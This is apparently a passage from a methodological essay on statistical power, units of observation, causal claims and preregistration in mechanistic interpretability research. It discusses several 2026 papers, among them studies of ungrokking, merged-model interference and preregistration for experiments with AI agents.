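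### How many observations a test needs

Bugaud uses a power analysis to calculate the sample size for each stage. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%.

Suppose a team wants to know whether an explanation score predicts steering success across features, and would care about a correlation of 0.3 or more, which is 9% of the variance. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the approximate number of features is:

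n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With r = 0.3, arctanh(r) is 0.310, so n is (2.80/0.310)² + 3, or about 85. Controlling for depth as a single number requires one more feature. Treating each of 26 layers as its own category instead requires 25 more, for a total of 110.

By the same formula, the sign-error study, with its ten model-task cells, would detect a true correlation of 0.6 only 45% of the time, even if the cells were independent. Restriction of range might reduce that correlation to 0.29, which the study would detect about 12% of the time.

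Noisy measurements also increase the sample needed. In the earlier attenuation example, unreliable scores reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.18. Detecting a correlation of 0.18 takes about 250 features, compared with about 30 for 0.5. A team that plans for 0.5 and tests only 30 features will probably miss the correlation if its scores are this unreliable.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that a small pilot can predict how much testing is needed to certify a claim about a mechanism, so researchers could register the planned amount of testing along with the claim. The paper also warns that a few very hard cases account for most of the testing. The share of claims left undecided falls with the inverse square root of the amount of testing, so halving that share takes four times as much testing.

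### What counts as one observation

Bugaud's claim is about a population of networks, so each newly trained network is one observation. Claims about language models can be about several different populations:

| What the researcher samples | What a consistent result supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The intervention works on other inputs of this kind | Other concepts and models |
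| Concepts or facts | The method works for other things to steer or edit | Other models |
| Features or components | The score predicts which parts of this network respond | Other dictionaries and networks |
| Training seeds | Other runs of the same recipe give the same result | Other recipes |
| Model families | The result holds across designs and training data | Families unlike those tested |

Someone who wants to edit facts in one model needs a representative sample of facts and prompts, not hundreds of copies of the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) takes this approach with GPT-2 Small. It treats each test as a random draw of an input and an intervention, and estimates the average score over all draws. The result can change with the range of interventions sampled, so a claim has to specify that range.

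A common mistake is to count repeated measurements as independent observations. Suppose a team steers towards 10 concepts and measures each on 100 prompts. If outcomes for the same concept have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size for a claim about concepts in general is:

n_effective = (10 × 100) / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 33

Adding more prompts per concept hardly increases the effective sample size, which is already close to its limit of 10/0.3, or about 33. Spreading the same 1,000 outputs across 40 concepts, with 25 prompts each, raises it to about 122.

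*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) applies this reasoning to its own results. One experiment made two attempts on each of three test pairs, and both attempts on a pair always identified the same attention head. The paper therefore reports a p-value of 0.125, which counts three independent successes with a 50% chance each. Counting all six attempts as independent would have given 0.016.

Training seeds matter because two runs of the same recipe can produce different mechanisms. *The price of knowing how a network computes* reports that ordinary training can move networks across boundaries that affect how researchers should test claims about their mechanisms. Runs of the same recipe end up on different sides, and a single run can cross back and forth without changing accuracy. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a visual model based on a fruit fly's wiring, found that the circuits meeting its criterion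 varied between trained copies. It recommends that a claim specify the model family, the intervention, how the circuit is represented and the trained copy for which the claim holds.

For large models, researchers can retrain a small part instead of the whole, for example by fine-tuning the same base model several times with different seeds or by training several SAEs on it. These repetitions test whether the result depends on the retrained part, but they all share one base model. Model families are the hardest unit to sample, since most studies cover fewer than ten. Reporting the effect in each family is usually more informative than pooling all families into one p-value.

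### Matching the claim to the evidence

A large sample is no help if the experiment answers a different question from the one in the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the three levels of causal question proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

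| Question | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A probe predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Does changing them change refusal? | Steering changes the refusal rate | An intervention here works under the tested conditions |
| Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | A comparison for the same input | The change would have worked in this case |

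Evidence from one row doesn't establish a claim in the next. A successful intervention doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, which statisticians call the estimand, and to state whether the available evidence can determine it.

They regard claims of the third kind as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a specified change to the activations. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change and compare the answers, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The difficulty is real for questions about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous. The researcher must then know which change to the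 activations corresponds to that recognition and nothing else.

Their scheme identifies the kind of evidence a claim needs but not the amount, so it doesn't replace measures such as incremental R².

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a related rule borrowed from econometrics. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. They would list the assumptions behind the claim in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. They would also explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

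For instance, researchers who copy activations from one run into another usually assume that this doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that such copying can produce the expected change in behaviour even when the model doesn't normally depend on the copied direction. Lin and Liu also cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This undermines the assumption that an SAE finds the model's one true set of features. Steering with a feature doesn't require that assumption, so disclosing assumptions would also show readers which claims still hold when one fails.

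Lin and Liu's audit of existing papers is weaker than their proposal. In ten papers chosen to cover several methods, they found no dedicated section on such assumptions, although six papers discussed some of them. Five papers treated a measure of fit as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. None was coded as having a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 were coded as substituting a measure of fit for support for a causal claim, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

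But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which rarely reveal what sections a paper contains. The "0 of 30" is therefore poor evidence about the papers. The "0 of 10" is more credible because it came from searching the main texts. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case because it shows how unclear current papers are, but it could equally show that abstracts contain too little information or that the coding rules are vague.

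One of their examples is also unfair. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways in the original study of indirect object identification, but that study did identify the circuit's backup heads.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that the required sections could become boilerplate. Reviewers could guard against this by asking what finding would count against each assumption, since a stock paragraph is unlikely to include one.

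### Auditing after publication

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want scrutiny to continue after peer review. They describe two published studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn certain mathematical operations. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared.

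One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper. Users would develop guidelines from what they learn there, much as biologists agreed on what to report about experiments that measure gene activity. Another proposal is a tool that would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and flag the claim if any of them turned out to be wrong. For example, if causal tracing were found to be faulty, the tool would flag claims about every editing method that uses it to choose which layers to edit.

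Lan and colleagues argue that practical success is not proof enough, because someone still has to define success, and a model may steer well on one benchmark and badly elsewhere. They expect some people to object that standards restrict creativity, so they suggest keeping the guidelines minimal and open to revision.

Reviewers on such a platform could catch errors visible in published numbers, like the mislabelled confidence intervals in the preprint on 90 SAEs, but they couldn't recover comparisons that nobody recorded. The platform also needs reviewers willing to do unglamorous work, and Lan and colleagues concede that it has no active users yet.

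### Two records of registered predictions

Preregistration deals with the unrecorded comparisons, and two studies from 2026 show what it looks like when researchers publish every verdict.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how a model with 11.5 million parameters learns a grammatical rule and then loses it. Trained on web text, the model correctly continued sentences like "Sue cried because" with "she" 94% of the time by step 925, but almost never by step 3,500. They proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough, and tested this by editing the text. As they changed more instances of "an" to "a" before vowels, the model's accuracy on such phrases fell from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and 0%. They changed training data rather than weights or activations, but the result is the kind of dose-response relationship Bugaud asks for.

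Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if a measure fails its validity check, or if an edit to the training text damages unrelated abilities. In one test, the model lost the pronoun rule in all three runs, as predicted, but in two of them it also got worse at unrelated tasks, so they did not count the prediction as a pass.

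The "unscoreable" category is useful because a prediction can't be tested with a broken instrument. Researchers could also use it to hide failures, so they should fix the rules for it in advance and report the range of possible results. Here the pass rate would be 52% if all eight unscoreable predictions had failed and 71% if all had passed.

Li and Sreedhar also named seven results that would refute particular claims, and two of them occurred. In one, adding supporting text back did not restore the lost rule, even at three times the density that sustains the rule in another set of texts.

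*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) tests a diagnostic for merged models, which are made by fine-tuning a model separately on two tasks and adding both sets of weight changes to the original. Merged models sometimes perform badly, and a common explanation is interference, the difference between the merged model's activations and what you would get by adding the separate effects of the two changes. Zhu removed the interference completely from models whose performance had collapsed, and none of them recovered. Interference was a real property of these models, but measuring it did not show how to fix them.

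Of the original study's 14 predictions, 7 held, 4 failed and 3 were split. A prediction was split if its general claim held but its predicted numbers did not. For one of these, Zhu expected a share of 4% to 8% and measured 12.6%. Such totals depend on how researchers divide up their predictions. Zhu registered the direction and size of another effect as two predictions, which gave one success and one failure. If Zhu had registered them as one prediction, it would have been another split.

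Zhu also recorded a confidence for each prediction, ten of them as percentages. These percentages add up to 6.0 expected successes, and five of the ten predictions held, while one had a split result. But the average confidence was 60% for the predictions that held and 57.5% for those that failed, so confidence barely distinguished the two groups. Recording confidence is still good practice, because a success the researcher considered 95% likely is less informative than one considered 50% likely.

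The record also shows that preregistration can't make a measurement valid. Zhu first used low numerical precision to measure how much interference each layer generates, and later found that 75% to 90% of the result was rounding error. One failed prediction was that two pairs of tasks would differ by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0. The measured factor was 1.02 to 1.15 at low precision, but 1.81 to 1.90 at higher precision, which is within the predicted range. Zhu also predicted that even very different task pairs would give similar values, and attributes that similarity to rounding. Under Li and Sreedhar's rules, checking the instrument might have made both predictions unscoreable.

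*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) includes a similar record of 70 predictions for its original experiments. It also lists the unregistered analyses, so readers can tell which results were exploratory.

### Objections to preregistration

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) contains the fullest recent debate. It covers behavioural experiments that use AI agents as participants, for instance in economic games, but the same objections apply to interpretability because researchers in both fields can often run another variation in minutes.

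Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments make it easier to search for a version that works. To illustrate, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number mentioned earlier sways language models, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have selected settings to support almost any conclusion.

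When new test data are easy to produce, sceptics can test a claim on new prompts themselves. Sharing code makes this easier, but it reproduces only the version the authors chose to publish. Vaccaro adds that reviewers rarely have time to try the alternatives. Preregistration is therefore most valuable when new test data are scarce or expensive, as with claims about model families.

A second worry is that fixed plans discourage discovery. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and confirm the important ones separately. A plan can also have stages, with rules for how early results will change the later design. Zhu revised the plan after the first round of results and registered new predictions. The three predictions about removing interference held, but a prediction that activation direction would help forecast interference in new task pairs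 failed. Revising a plan this way is a legitimate way to learn from failure, although predictions made after the revision will probably succeed more often than earlier ones.

The third objection is harder to answer. Any one combination of model, prompt and settings is arbitrary, and registering it in advance doesn't make it representative. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of combinations and a rule for summarising them, as a multiverse analysis does. The summary might be the average effect or the worst case. This takes more computing, and someone still has to decide which combinations belong in the set.

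Finally, researchers could run the experiment first and write the plan afterwards. Private records offer little protection against this. *Same Fix, Different Weights* reports that its plan had no external timestamp and specified how to grade the results but not the design. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) posted its plans in a public code repository, which is better, but did not use an independent registry.

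Even a registry shows only when someone filed a plan, not when they first looked at the data. This is a particular problem for public models, which anyone can test before registering. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. A dishonest researcher could still lie, but would leave more evidence that could expose the lie. An honest disclosure would show where a prediction came from, which readers needed to know about the forecast that Phi-4 would resist steering.

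A stronger safeguard is to ensure that the test data can't exist before the plan, as Bugaud's first stage requires. A team could file its plan with a registry and commit to choosing its test prompts, concepts or training seeds with a public random number to be published the following week. It could still explore other samples beforehand, but it could not know which samples the test would use.
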